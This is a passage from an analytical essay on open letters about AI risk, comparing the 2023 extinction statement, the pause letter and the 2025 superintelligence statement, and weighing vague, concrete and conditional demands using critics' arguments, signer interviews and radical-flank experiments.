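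Other signers signed for different reasons. The environmental writer Bill McKibben told O'Brien that the world had ignored early warnings about climate change and would be smart to think this problem through in time. Krueger said he was not committed to any particular kind of risk and saw many ways things could go badly.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this sort of consensus an *incompletely theorised agreement*. Judges, for example, can agree that a defendant should win while disagreeing about which theory of law explains why. They can decide the case without settling that disagreement, which they might never do.

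The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the extinction statement. Judges who agree on a verdict decide what happens to the defendant, whereas the signers agreed on a ranking of dangers and left open what anyone should do about it and why. Sunstein also discussed agreements in which people endorse an abstract principle, such as equality, but disagree about what it requires. These agreements can hold a group together while it works out the details, but they can also postpone a quarrel until somebody has to act.

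The sentence drew signers from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, according to the center's newsletter. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, still thought the list looked narrow. He saw clusters on the American West Coast and in Toronto but hardly anyone from the Midwest or the South, and imagined a congressional aide asking where the community bankers and car dealers were.

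The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but two days after its release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he thought spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". After seeing that most of the headlines were about extinction, he concluded that he should have paid more attention to that word and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

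Sunstein's idea doesn't cover this case, because Schneier disagreed with the other signers about the claim itself, not just the reasons for it. Anyone who saw his name and concluded that a leading security expert feared extinction was mistaken. One signer's confusion is weak evidence about the rest, but Schneier writes about technological risk for a living, and even he misjudged how others would read the 22-word statement.

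### Executives who sign and keep building

The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), on the day the statement appeared. They argued that if the signers believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the signers thought the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee, they argued, then other risks from AI were more urgent. They suspected that most signers held the second view.

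Hendrycks accepted that the danger lay in the future. He told O'Brien that nobody was saying GPT-4 or ChatGPT posed such a threat, and he compared the signers to nuclear scientists who urged caution in the 1930s, before anyone had built a bomb. This is a fair answer to part of the dilemma, because a danger ten years away is already urgent if it takes ten years to build the institutions that could contain it. But it doesn't explain why executives should keep bringing the danger closer.

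Cowen suggested the executives might say that if they left the field, someone less responsible would take over. He thought this answer was legitimate but would persuade few people, because in politics "if you are explaining, you are losing". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. That might apply to a chief executive, but it is a poor explanation of why McKibben signed, or Hinton, who had just given up his job at Google.

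Lazar and colleagues worried more specifically that the regulations the executives favoured would strengthen the executives' own position. The statement proposed no regulations. A week earlier, however, Altman and two colleagues had called for cooperation among the leading AI companies and an international agency like the one for nuclear energy, and Altman also supported government licences for the most advanced models. Readers who wondered what the signers wanted could therefore already find OpenAI's answer. Hendrycks avoided a dispute among the signers by leaving out remedies, but this also left the best-known signers free to promote their own.

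### A priority with no measure of success

Cowen also complained that the statement came with no white paper and no recommendations. If scientists found an asteroid heading for Earth, he wrote, they would have specific ideas about deflecting it and preparing defences. In his view, experts who say the world might end but recommend nothing invite people to ignore them until they have a plan. The statement's brevity might even mean that the group could agree on nothing else.

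The asteroid example can also support the statement. Astronomers who spotted an asteroid would presumably announce it before agreeing on how to deflect it, and other people might design the rocket. A warning can come before a plan if others are ready to act on it. John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, judged the statement roughly by this standard. In *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review, he said that such warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously and begin drawing up ways to manage AI.

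A government that takes the sentence seriously could still respond in almost any way. Cowen expected that talk of extinction would lead national security officials, whose priority is to defeat foreign adversaries, to take over the subject. They would insist that American AI stay ahead, which he saw as a reason to speed up research. Most of the signers would not have welcomed faster research, but their sentence doesn't rule it out.

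The comparison with pandemics doesn't set much of a standard either. Cowen pointed out that the United States was "not remotely prepared" for the next pandemic even after more than a million deaths from the last one. A government could therefore treat AI like pandemics by neglecting both. That would fall far short of the effort Hendrycks called for in the Center for AI Safety's press release.

A defender can fairly reply that the statement had a different purpose. If the aim was to let researchers speak openly, a reasonable test of Hendrycks's goal would be whether more of them did so and whether they suffered for it. That test would not measure whether the risk had become a priority.

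### Extinction and present harms

Critics' most common objection in 2023 was that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Lazar and colleagues wanted the possibility of extinction to be part of the conversation without dominating it. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. In their view, AI systems were already causing harm and were sure to worsen inequality, governments and companies could use them to undermine freedom, and people could act on these problems immediately. They also asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work of dealing with the AI it already had.

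Hendrycks told O'Brien that society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of current products while starting to address the catastrophes that might follow. The center argued in its newsletter that the two sets of problems often had the same solutions. One example was a proposal by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, to make developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause. Such liability could cover both copyright infringement and helping someone make a chemical weapon. The center said it supported this and several other proposals from researchers who worked mainly on present harms.

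In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues responded in detail to the idea of doing both. They pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics can study only so many dangers. Attention is also limited, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. The researchers were happy for some research on extinction to continue, much as a few people work on asteroid strikes, and objected only to making it a global priority.

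Richards and colleagues also gave an example in which the two goals conflict. Restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify might make sense to someone trying to prevent an autonomous system from escaping human control, but it could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies build monopolies.

The effect on present harms and extinction risk depends on the remedy. Liability would help with both, whereas a limit on open models might reduce one and worsen the other. Because the extinction statement proposes no remedy, its supporters could point to policies like liability and its critics to policies like limits on open models. Neither Lazar and colleagues nor Richards and colleagues measured whether concern about extinction had reduced the attention or money going to present harms. The argument was still being made in 2025, when Brookings' *Are AI existential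 risks real* recommended dealing with more urgent harms first, especially as researchers had limited resources.

### Opposition to a sentence without a remedy

If disputes about remedies were the main obstacle to agreement, a sentence that proposed no remedies should have met little resistance. The best evidence would come from people who refused the center's request to sign. Roose noted that Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, had not signed by the day of release, and the center reported the same of Meta's leaders. Neither account says whether the center had approached them, so they may have refused, ignored an email, or never received one.

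Public critics of the statement are a better guide because they explained what they disagreed with. They found fault with almost every part of it.

| Part of the sentence | Objection |
|---|---|
| "risk of extinction" | Ng, in *Existential Risk?*, could not see how AI could cause extinction; Richards and colleagues thought it possible but extremely unlikely |
| "from AI" | Lazar and colleagues thought this implied a machine acting on its own, when people misusing AI were likely to do the same damage sooner |
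| "global priority" | Richards and colleagues feared that it would divert effort from more pressing problems |
| "alongside … pandemics and nuclear war" | Lazar and colleagues replied that the world was in a pandemic and that the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat |

These critics are not a representative sample, since people with mild doubts rarely write essays about them. But they were not outsiders. Richards and two of the three researchers who wrote with him belonged to Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio works. The third, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, was a vice president at Google, where several executives had signed.

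The extinction statement asks its signatories to do very little but to believe a good deal. Someone who thinks that AI will never threaten humanity's survival cannot honestly sign it, but might sign a text that demanded far more action and didn't mention extinction. Richards and colleagues, for instance, thought that everyone could probably agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, which is a definite prohibition that a government could break.

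## The case for a concrete demand

Campaigners who favour concrete demands want to be able to say exactly what an AI company has done wrong, as critics could if a government agreed to keep AI out of its nuclear chain of command and then broke the agreement. They specify who must do what, and by when, so that people can see whether the companies comply.

### An actor, an act and a date

A company that began training a model more powerful than GPT-4 in the third month of the proposed pause would have refused the demand, whatever its chief executive said about safety.

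The demand also concerned so few companies that a reporter could telephone all of them in a morning. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *on the fli open letter* that he thought at most four organisations could train a model above GPT-4 within the next six months.

Outsiders could in principle check the answers. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, explained how in an interview with the news site Semafor (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). He said that few companies make the specialised chips, and that the data centres housing them use megawatts of power and are visible from space. He compared controlling the chips to controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, and wanted chipmakers to have to know who their big customers were.

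But satellite images can't show what a data centre is doing. The pause letter allowed companies to keep running their existing models, so an inspector would also need records of how they were using their chips. Tegmark also expected developers to eventually build equally powerful models with far less hardware, which would let them stay below any fixed limit on computing power.

A limit on training gives a regulator something to enforce. Mowshowitz considered training by far the most promising stage for restraining AI, because it is slow and expensive and requires specialised equipment and expertise. Once a company has released a model, almost anyone can build new tools on it.

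A concrete demand might also help companies that would like to slow down. The Future of Life Institute wrote that it believed the leading laboratories wanted a pause but felt pressure to keep up with their competitors. A public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure, but a general appeal for caution would not, since each company could interpret it differently and none could tell whether the others were complying. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist and one of the early signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop.

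As a precedent, the institute cited the scientists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, leading scientists and government experts ruled out certain experiments and designed rules for doing others safely. The institute credits them with enabling rapid progress in biotechnology. Asilomar is a good example of a pause that ended with workable rules, but the scientists were restricting their own field's experiments rather than those of companies in a commercial race.

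### What the companies' refusal proved

Campaigners can use a concrete demand even after it fails. A year after the pause letter, Aguirre wrote that the leading developers had shown "beyond all doubt" that they were mainly committed to speed and their own competitive advantage. He concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside.

Aguirre's account of the companies' motives goes further than the evidence. If the institute was right that the companies wanted a pause but feared their competitors, a company may have kept training only because it didn't trust the others to stop. Some executives may have thought that a six-month pause would achieve nothing. The letter asked every laboratory to stop at once, and none could agree to that on behalf of the rest. Aguirre's conclusion about lawmakers still holds, because even a company willing to stop alongside its rivals needs somebody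 to make them stop.

Tegmark told Albergotti that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He believed many people were anxious about AI but feared being called Luddites, and his main goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. By that standard, he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter". He pointed to Senate hearings and to people from far outside AI who had begun to weigh in.

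The Center for AI Safety had almost the same goal for its 22-word statement. Tegmark pursued it with a letter demanding a pause, which reporters could ask companies about and opponents had to argue against. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute said the proposed pause could "channel the political will" for slower measures such as regulation. The institute noted that UNESCO had used the letter to urge governments to move faster on AI ethics.

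If an organiser makes a demand without expecting anyone to meet it, companies and officials who learn this may take the next demand less literally. Tegmark's recollection may not be fully reliable, since he gave it in September 2023, just as the six months ran out, when he had good reason to say that he had foreseen the result. In the letter's first week, the institute had called a pause by the competing companies its "central hope". The institute could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, but readers of the letter couldn't have known how low its expectations were.

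### What a signature reveals about the signer

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for a message that someone can send without giving anything up, and that therefore reveals little about what the sender will do. A signature on a mild statement can be cheap talk, because people who would oppose any real restriction on AI can sign it as easily as people who would support one. More of the opponents would probably refuse to sign a demanding statement.

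Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organiser approaches 1,000 people, of whom 500 would back real restrictions on AI if a government proposed them. If the text is mild, 90 per cent of these backers and 60 per cent of the others sign it. If it is demanding, only half the backers sign, since some dislike its details or fear for their jobs, but just 5 per cent of the others do.

| Text | Backers who sign | Others who sign | Total names | Backers as a share of names |
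|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 450 | 300 | 750 | 60% |
| Demanding | 250 | 25 | 275 | 91% |

The mild text gets almost three times as many signatures as the demanding one, but a signature on it is only weak evidence that the signer is a backer. Half of the 1,000 people are backers, compared with 60 per cent of those who sign the mild text and 91 per cent of those who sign the demanding one. This is because backers are one and a half times as likely as other people to sign the mild text and ten times as likely to sign the demanding one.

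A missing name is more informative on the mild text than on the demanding one. Backers make up 50 of the 250 people who don't sign the mild text (20 per cent), but 250 of the 725 who don't sign the demanding text (about 34 per cent). A journalist looking for politicians who oppose any action on AI should therefore check who didn't sign the mild text. A legislator who needs witnesses to defend a bill should start with the people who signed the demanding text.

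The mild text's list of signers also includes 200 more backers in total, mixed in with 300 other people. An organiser who can ask signers afterwards what they would support might prefer that longer list, but an official who sees only the names can't tell the backers from the others.

### Early signers of the pause letter

The illustration assumes that people read a demand as something that might happen. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews are the best evidence on whether signers of the pause letter read its demand that way. The two students emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public. They also emailed nearly every early signer connected to MIT, because they expected MIT addresses to work. They asked for half-hour interviews and offered two online questionnaires to those without time to talk. Replies came from five continents, and the respondents included retired academics,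 active researchers, law professors and chief executives. The paper is unreviewed, but the interviewees approved how it represented them.

The interviewees had little hope of a pause, but many sympathised with the call for one. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit".

Some signers disagreed with the request itself. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the prominent names could give the letter public impact. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, said he did not want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing". James Koppel, a software researcher, did not think systems more powerful than GPT-4 were safe to develop at all. Perilli and Koppel signed the same demand,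 so specific wording does not guarantee that signers share a position.

The interviewees agreed much more closely on a weaker claim. All of them thought AI was developing too fast, and none thought it could be left entirely to the free market. Perilli, for example, wanted regulators to be able to examine the data and methods companies used to train their models. Someone like him might well count as a backer of real restrictions under the definition in the illustration. Signing the pause letter may therefore have been a fairly good sign that someone wanted some regulation, but a poor sign that they would defend a six-month pause.

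The same arithmetic illustrates the second problem. Suppose "backer" now means someone who would defend this particular pause, and 500 of the 1,000 people are again backers. If 25 per cent of the others sign the demanding text to attract attention, rather than 5 per cent, the list grows from 275 to 375 names, but the backers' share falls from 91 to 67 per cent. If a third of the others sign, the share is 60 per cent, no better than with the mild text. Signing a demand is the best evidence of what signers support when they believe that somebody might carry it out.

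Their reasons for signing were still practical. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would, and he wanted the regulators' attention. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, even if the moratorium failed. Struckman and Kupiec credited the proposal's concreteness with bringing these people together and starting hundreds of conversations.

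The interviews may understate how much the signers believed in a pause. They took place mostly in April and May 2023, after weeks of public criticism and when no laboratory showed any sign of stopping. Some signers who had been hopeful in March may have remembered expecting little. Signers with reservations may also have been more eager to explain themselves to two students than signers who agreed with every word.

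### Mild proposals and grave warnings

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, thinks a small ask can make a serious warning less believable. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) criticises people who believe AI may kill everyone but talk to politicians about lesser dangers or propose minor rules. He argues that listeners notice the mismatch and suspect another motive.

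Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say much more about extinction and to propose regulation strong enough to prevent it. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill concluded that it was slightly too controversial and might have survived in a milder form.

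Soares drew the opposite conclusion from how national politicians talked about regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would protect established technology companies from new competitors. Soares took this to mean that they saw an ordinary dispute about a growing industry and had not understood that anyone feared extinction. He asked why the bill's supporters would want annual reports if they really expected everyone to die, and called such a proposal "fishy".

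Other explanations are possible. People who think a disaster is possible but unlikely might sincerely want companies to report on their safety work, and people who think it is likely might support reporting because they can't get anything stronger. Soares admitted that he and his friend had each found support for what they already believed, so the bill's defeat did not show who was right.

He also drew evidence from the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which was due out later in 2025. The title makes their position clear. Of about seven national security professionals they asked for endorsements, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one reported having no time. Most people they reached through distant personal connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also said something favourable.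 The friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their sense of what people in Washington would accept.

Soares acknowledged that most of the famous people he and Yudkowsky emailed without an introduction did not reply. Most people working in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, although some praised the book in private. He and Yudkowsky tried to record every attempt but soon lost track, so nobody can calculate an overall success rate.

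Even a complete record would be weak evidence about demands, because a person can recommend a book as important without accepting its proposals for governments. Soares wrote that the milder reactions among his distant contacts amounted to "this sure is an important issue that people should be discussing", which is about as much as people said by signing the extinction statement. The elected officials, who would have to vote for any restriction, were the ones who kept their praise private. Soares's friend added that bluntness might not have worked in 2023 even though it worked in 2025.

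One commenter objected that a stricter SB 1047 would obviously have been less likely to pass, and asked which opponents a stronger bill could have won over, since AI companies and investors had lobbied even against the weak one. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, aimed squarely at preventing extinction. He recalled thinking that such a bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public debate, though he conceded that this might be hindsight. The commenter also credited the new openness in Washington almost entirely to improvements in AI. Soares answered that congressional staff had been receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates deserved some of the credit.

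Another commenter, who put the risk of catastrophe at around 25 per cent, could not honestly tell officials that AI development was ridiculous and should stop, because some ways of stopping it might make things much worse. The commenter compared this to leftists in Iran who called for an end to the Shah's regime but did not control what replaced it. Even a large demand should therefore be made more specific. "Stop" could mean a monitored pause with a planned end or an indefinite ban enforced by a single powerful agency, and a person might support the pause but oppose the ban.

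A commenter who had worked at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, described an experience that partly supports Soares. The commenter had expected to recruit people through more familiar complaints about AI and persuade them about extinction risk later. The organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group of 80,000 people, shared PauseAI's material, but the commenter said nobody responded. This is one anecdote, and the artists may have disliked the material for other reasons, but it is a reason not to assume that a less alarming message will bring in more people.

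Soares mostly wants people to state the danger as they see it, which doesn't always mean making a large demand. He considers it acceptable, for example, for a developer to say that all AI companies should ideally shut down but that he is building the technology anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. The extinction statement clearly names the danger, but it is more open to his complaint about annual reports, since it warns that everyone might die and asks for nothing in particular. Seth Lazar and his colleagues had made a similar complaint about the executives who signed it.

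### Too much for some and too little for others

Every detail in a demand gives someone a reason to refuse it. Many of the objections to the pause letter collected in Mowshowitz's 2023 commentary concerned the pause itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, thought a six-month pause would achieve nothing and that a premature alarm would make people ignore later ones. Jessica Taylor, who has worked on AI safety, believed language models were a distraction from the path to human-level AI, so she saw no reason to slow them down. Arvind Narayanan called the proposed containment "worse than the disease".

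The length of the pause was also a difficulty. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked why it should last six months. Mowshowitz answered that six weeks would make no difference and nobody could win agreement for six years, so six months was a reasonable guess. Responding to a critique by Matthew Barnett, he also acknowledged that a much longer pause might be dangerous, because computing power would continue to improve and developers might make a sudden leap when they resumed training.

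The pause letter's concrete demand did not satisfy people who wanted a plan. Tyler Cowen, who later faulted the extinction statement for recommending nothing, complained that the letter did not address how government would carry out a pause or where it would lead. Mowshowitz compared this to refusing to call for a ceasefire until everyone had settled the trade agreement that would follow. The comparison is fair for a two-page letter, but Cowen's complaint suggests that critics of a vague statement may respond to a more specific one by asking for more detail.

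Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason. In a TIME article published the day the letter was released, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed. But he thought the letter, which called for a pause of "at least 6 months", understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it".

Two months later Yudkowsky signed the extinction statement, which asked for even less. This makes sense if he was worried about what his signature would imply. Signing a request for a six-month pause might have suggested that he thought six months was about right, whereas the extinction statement proposed no response at all. Soares, who largely shared Yudkowsky's views, signed the pause letter as a step in the right direction, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to support a partial remedy.

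A wider consultation might have avoided some refusals. Daniel Eth, an AI researcher, thought the petition was a mistake as executed. Mowshowitz took him to be saying that the organisers should have sought feedback from the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk. Mowshowitz disagreed, because he thought a draft passed around that community would certainly have leaked and opponents would have attacked it before it had the support of any signatories. He also estimated that consultation would have taken two months, a long time in the spring of 2023.

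### Whether the pause letter hurt the extinction statement

Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter but was glad it existed, because he thought it might get the labs used to cooperating. By October 2025 he had changed his mind, writing in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the letter had weakened the impact of the extinction statement, which he had signed. He also wrote that opponents had for years used the letter as a "club" against anyone who said future AI might be dangerous, claiming that all such people must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now.

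If he is right, a large ask can harm people who never supported it. He has followed the debate closely and had no obvious reason to invent a mistake of his own, but he did not say how large the damage was. It is also hard to know what those opponents would have said without the letter. They might instead have used Yudkowsky's article, which went further.

Social scientists have studied the related *radical flank effect*, which is the effect of a movement's more extreme groups on support for its moderate ones. An extreme group may make the moderates look reasonable by contrast, or it may hurt them by making the whole movement look extreme. Mowshowitz believes the extinction statement suffered from this kind of association.

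In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. People read about one group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's goals and tactics separately, which makes their work especially relevant to open letters, since a letter can make large demands by peaceful means.

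In the larger experiment, on climate change, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The 1,656 participants then rated their support for the moderate group on a 100-point scale.

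| First group's tactics | Support for the moderates after a moderate goal | Support for the moderates after a radical goal |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Destructive | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Destructive tactics raised support for the moderates by almost four points. The radical goal changed it by only about half a point on average, which was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the margin of error for that estimate at a little under three points either way, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one. Participants did notice the difference in goals, rating the first group's agenda at 66 out of 100 for radicalism when it wanted to end fossil fuels within a year and at 40 otherwise.

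The experiment on animal rights, with 1,116 participants, gave similar results. Violent or disruptive tactics slightly raised support for the moderate group, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. A demand to end all human consumption of animals made participants identify somewhat more with the moderate group but had no significant effect on their support for it. Support for the group that made the demand fell sharply, from 4.46 to 2.53.

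Other experiments have focused on tactics. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read invented newspaper articles about protests over university catering in Britain and fracking in the United States. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British study and reduced support for the radicals in the American one. In six earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, harmful or highly disruptive protests made people identify less with the causes behind them. Extreme tactics can therefore reduce sympathy for a cause even if they sometimes help its moderate groups.

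The pause letter made a large demand by peaceful means, so these experiments give little reason to think it made the extinction statement more popular with the public. They don't support Mowshowitz's claim of harm either, because a radical goal did not significantly reduce support for the moderates. But Simpson and colleagues warned that their design made participants more likely to contrast the two groups, since they read about them in quick succession. The moderates might lose support by association if more time passed in between, or if opponents worked to link the groups.

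Both conditions applied to the AI statements. The extinction statement came two months after the pause letter, and Mowshowitz complained that opponents treated everyone worried about AI as a supporter of the pause. He reported a similar case in 2025, when Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, described a new call to prohibit superintelligence as a "Stop AI" letter, although its signers had not asked anyone to stop building ordinary AI.

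Potential signers may also have reacted differently from the public. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still signed the extinction statement after the pause letter. The letter might have encouraged them to sign, by giving them a reason to show concern in a form that let them keep training models. But they might equally have signed if nobody had mentioned a pause.

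## The case for conditional and preparatory asks

An executive who won't stop training models today might agree to stop under certain conditions, or to help work out how rival companies could stop together. Two later statements ask for commitments of this kind. Both ask for more than the extinction statement and less than the pause letter.

A *conditional ask* is a demand that applies only until, or only if, stated conditions are met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for prohibiting superintelligence at least until scientists agreed it was safe and the public wanted it. A *preparatory ask* is a request to build the means for a later action without deciding to take it. Employees of AI companies made one in their July 2026 pacing statement.

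| Measure | Superintelligence statement | Pacing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | One act (developing superintelligence), with two conditions for ever allowing it | Tools for controlling the speed of AI development, with no list of tools |
| Immediacy | At once, though people disagree about what it would stop today | No date |
| Who must act | Nobody by name, though a prohibition implies governments | The US government, working with other countries |
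| Cost to the signer | High for companies trying to build superintelligence, low for most other people | Low for employees whose bosses also signed |

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (the superintelligence statement) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions are met. There must be "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it "safely and controllably", and the plan must have "strong public buy-in". A paragraph of context above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and mentions dangers ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction. The stated purpose, as in the extinction statement's preamble, is to create common knowledge, in this case of how many people oppose a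 rush to superintelligence.

The words "not lifted before" set only a minimum, like "at least" in the pause letter. Governments could keep the prohibition even after both conditions are met. News reports easily lost this detail. The opening of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban "until" there was scientific consensus, which suggests that the ban would then end. It also left out the condition about the public.

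The scientific condition doesn't specify whose agreement counts. AI researchers know most about the technology, but many of them work for companies that want to build it. The statement doesn't give the share of scientists who must agree or name a body that would ask them. It also doesn't define "safely" or set a numerical limit on risk. By contrast, Max Tegmark has said that before a company can start building a nuclear reactor, it must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Mowshowitz, who signed the superintelligence statement, doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

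The public condition is even looser, because "public buy-in" could mean a majority in an American opinion poll, a vote in a legislature or agreement across many countries. The statement also doesn't say whether the prohibition would return if support fell after a company had spent years and billions of dollars on a project.

DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, argues that the statement amounts to a permanent ban because nobody could cleanly meet either condition. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter similarly asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met such criteria. These objections go a little too far, since scientists have reached broad consensus on many questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer, without anyone setting a percentage beforehand. But tobacco companies disputed that consensus for years, and AI companies would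 have at least as much money at stake.

The loose conditions probably made the statement easier to sign, because people who think nobody will ever control a superintelligence can treat it as a permanent ban, while people who expect a solution in ten years can treat it as a delay. Limiting the statement to superintelligence helped too. One signer commented on Mowshowitz's post that it should also prohibit artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people, because a developer could turn AGI into superintelligence just by adding hardware. Another commenter also wanted this but replied that there probably wasn't enough consensus for it yet.

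### Whether signers must say how a ban would work

The statement's most persistent critic was Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to Mowshowitz, Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that without coordination between countries, someone would build superintelligence as soon as it became possible, and that coordination would require a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power", which he thought would be worse.

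He explained this at greater length in Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate later in 2025. A ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and Ball feared that the definition would cover a future model that he did not think would be inherently dangerous. The model he imagined had solved the great open problems in mathematics, was speeding up AI research and was better at law and programming than any human. He expected such a system by about 2030. He thought that in practice governments would allow the next generation of models and ban the one after that.

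The institute's description might exclude Ball's imaginary model, which does not clearly outperform everyone at essentially everything. But a regulator would have to decide before the company finished building the model, when nobody knew exactly what it could do. Mowshowitz interpreted the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. On that reading, someone still has to estimate the chance, and a cautious regulator would also prohibit systems that fall well short of the definition.

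Ball next argued that developers cannot find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and testing them under tight restrictions. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that work, which would give it a monopoly or perhaps turn it into a worldwide government cartel. Ball considered tyranny a more likely disaster than an AI takeover.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can usefully declare a value before they have a mechanism for achieving it. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander argued that a vague statement lets people discover that others care and then develop specific plans. He also questioned why the mechanism had to be the one Ball feared, and why even that one would be worse than doing nothing.

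Ball accepted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. He said he would have "remained silent" if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but the idea of "until proven safe" troubled him. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised, because he had imagined that the conditions were a compromise to attract people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball would have objected to a permanent ban too, though in different terms.

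If Ball was right about his own reasons, a condition can make a demand harder to accept. "Never build this" can pass for a moral position, but "don't build this until scientists agree" raises the questions of who will ask the scientists and who may do the research in the meantime. The conditions made the prohibition less permanent but more specific, and Ball objected to the institutions it would need.

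Tegmark answered that campaigners had rightly demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence.

Child labour is a good example of a moral demand that came before the legal details. Its weakness as a comparison with superintelligence is that campaigners could point to children already working in factories and mines, so legislators mostly had to settle ages, hours and exceptions. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, and Ball and Tegmark disagreed about whether the systems they expected in the next few years would be dangerous. Ball's reply is a strong argument against passing the statement into law as it stands, but a weaker one against signing it, since signers did not have to draft the law.

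Tegmark told Ball that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". He hoped that if enough people said they wanted some restriction on superintelligence, there would be political will for experts, including Ball, to write the law. But he also described the law he had in mind, which did not mention superintelligence. Companies would have to persuade independent experts that a powerful system would not cause certain harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government. Ball said this was a licensing regime rather than a ban.

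A licensing regime could still keep superintelligence off the market until developers could control it. But a panel of independent experts is much smaller than the group needed for a "broad scientific consensus", and the panel could approve a system that most of the public opposed. A person who signed because of the condition about public support might have been unhappy with Tegmark's version.

Ball worried about how such a regulator would act on the public's other concerns. He said he would not support a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not fear the results. He did fear that a panel of union representatives and other interested parties might block a beneficial model because it threatened jobs. He predicted that many signers had vaguer worries than Tegmark's, and Tegmark agreed that their reasons varied. Mike Mullen,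 a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security, while some religious leaders objected that superintelligence would harm human dignity. Ball's fear applies most strongly to the condition requiring public support, since people can withhold their support for any reason.

### The pacing statement clause by clause

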